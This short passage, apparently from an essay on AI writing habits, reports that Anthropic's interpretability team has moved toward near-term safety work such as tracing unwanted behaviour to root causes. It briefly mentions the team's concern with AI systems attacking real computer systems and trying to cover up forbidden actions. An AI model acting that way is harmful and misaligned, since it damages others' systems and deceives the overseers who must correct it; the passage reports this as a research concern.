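Anthropic's team has also shifted its focus from fully understanding networks' mechanisms, once its main aim, to work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update*. That work includes tracing unwanted behaviour to its root causes, and some of the methods might also work for bad writing habits. But the team is thinking of more serious behaviour, such as attacks on real computer systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions.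 With both companies concentrating on safety, outside researchers with open models may have to do much of the work on clichés and tidy endings.
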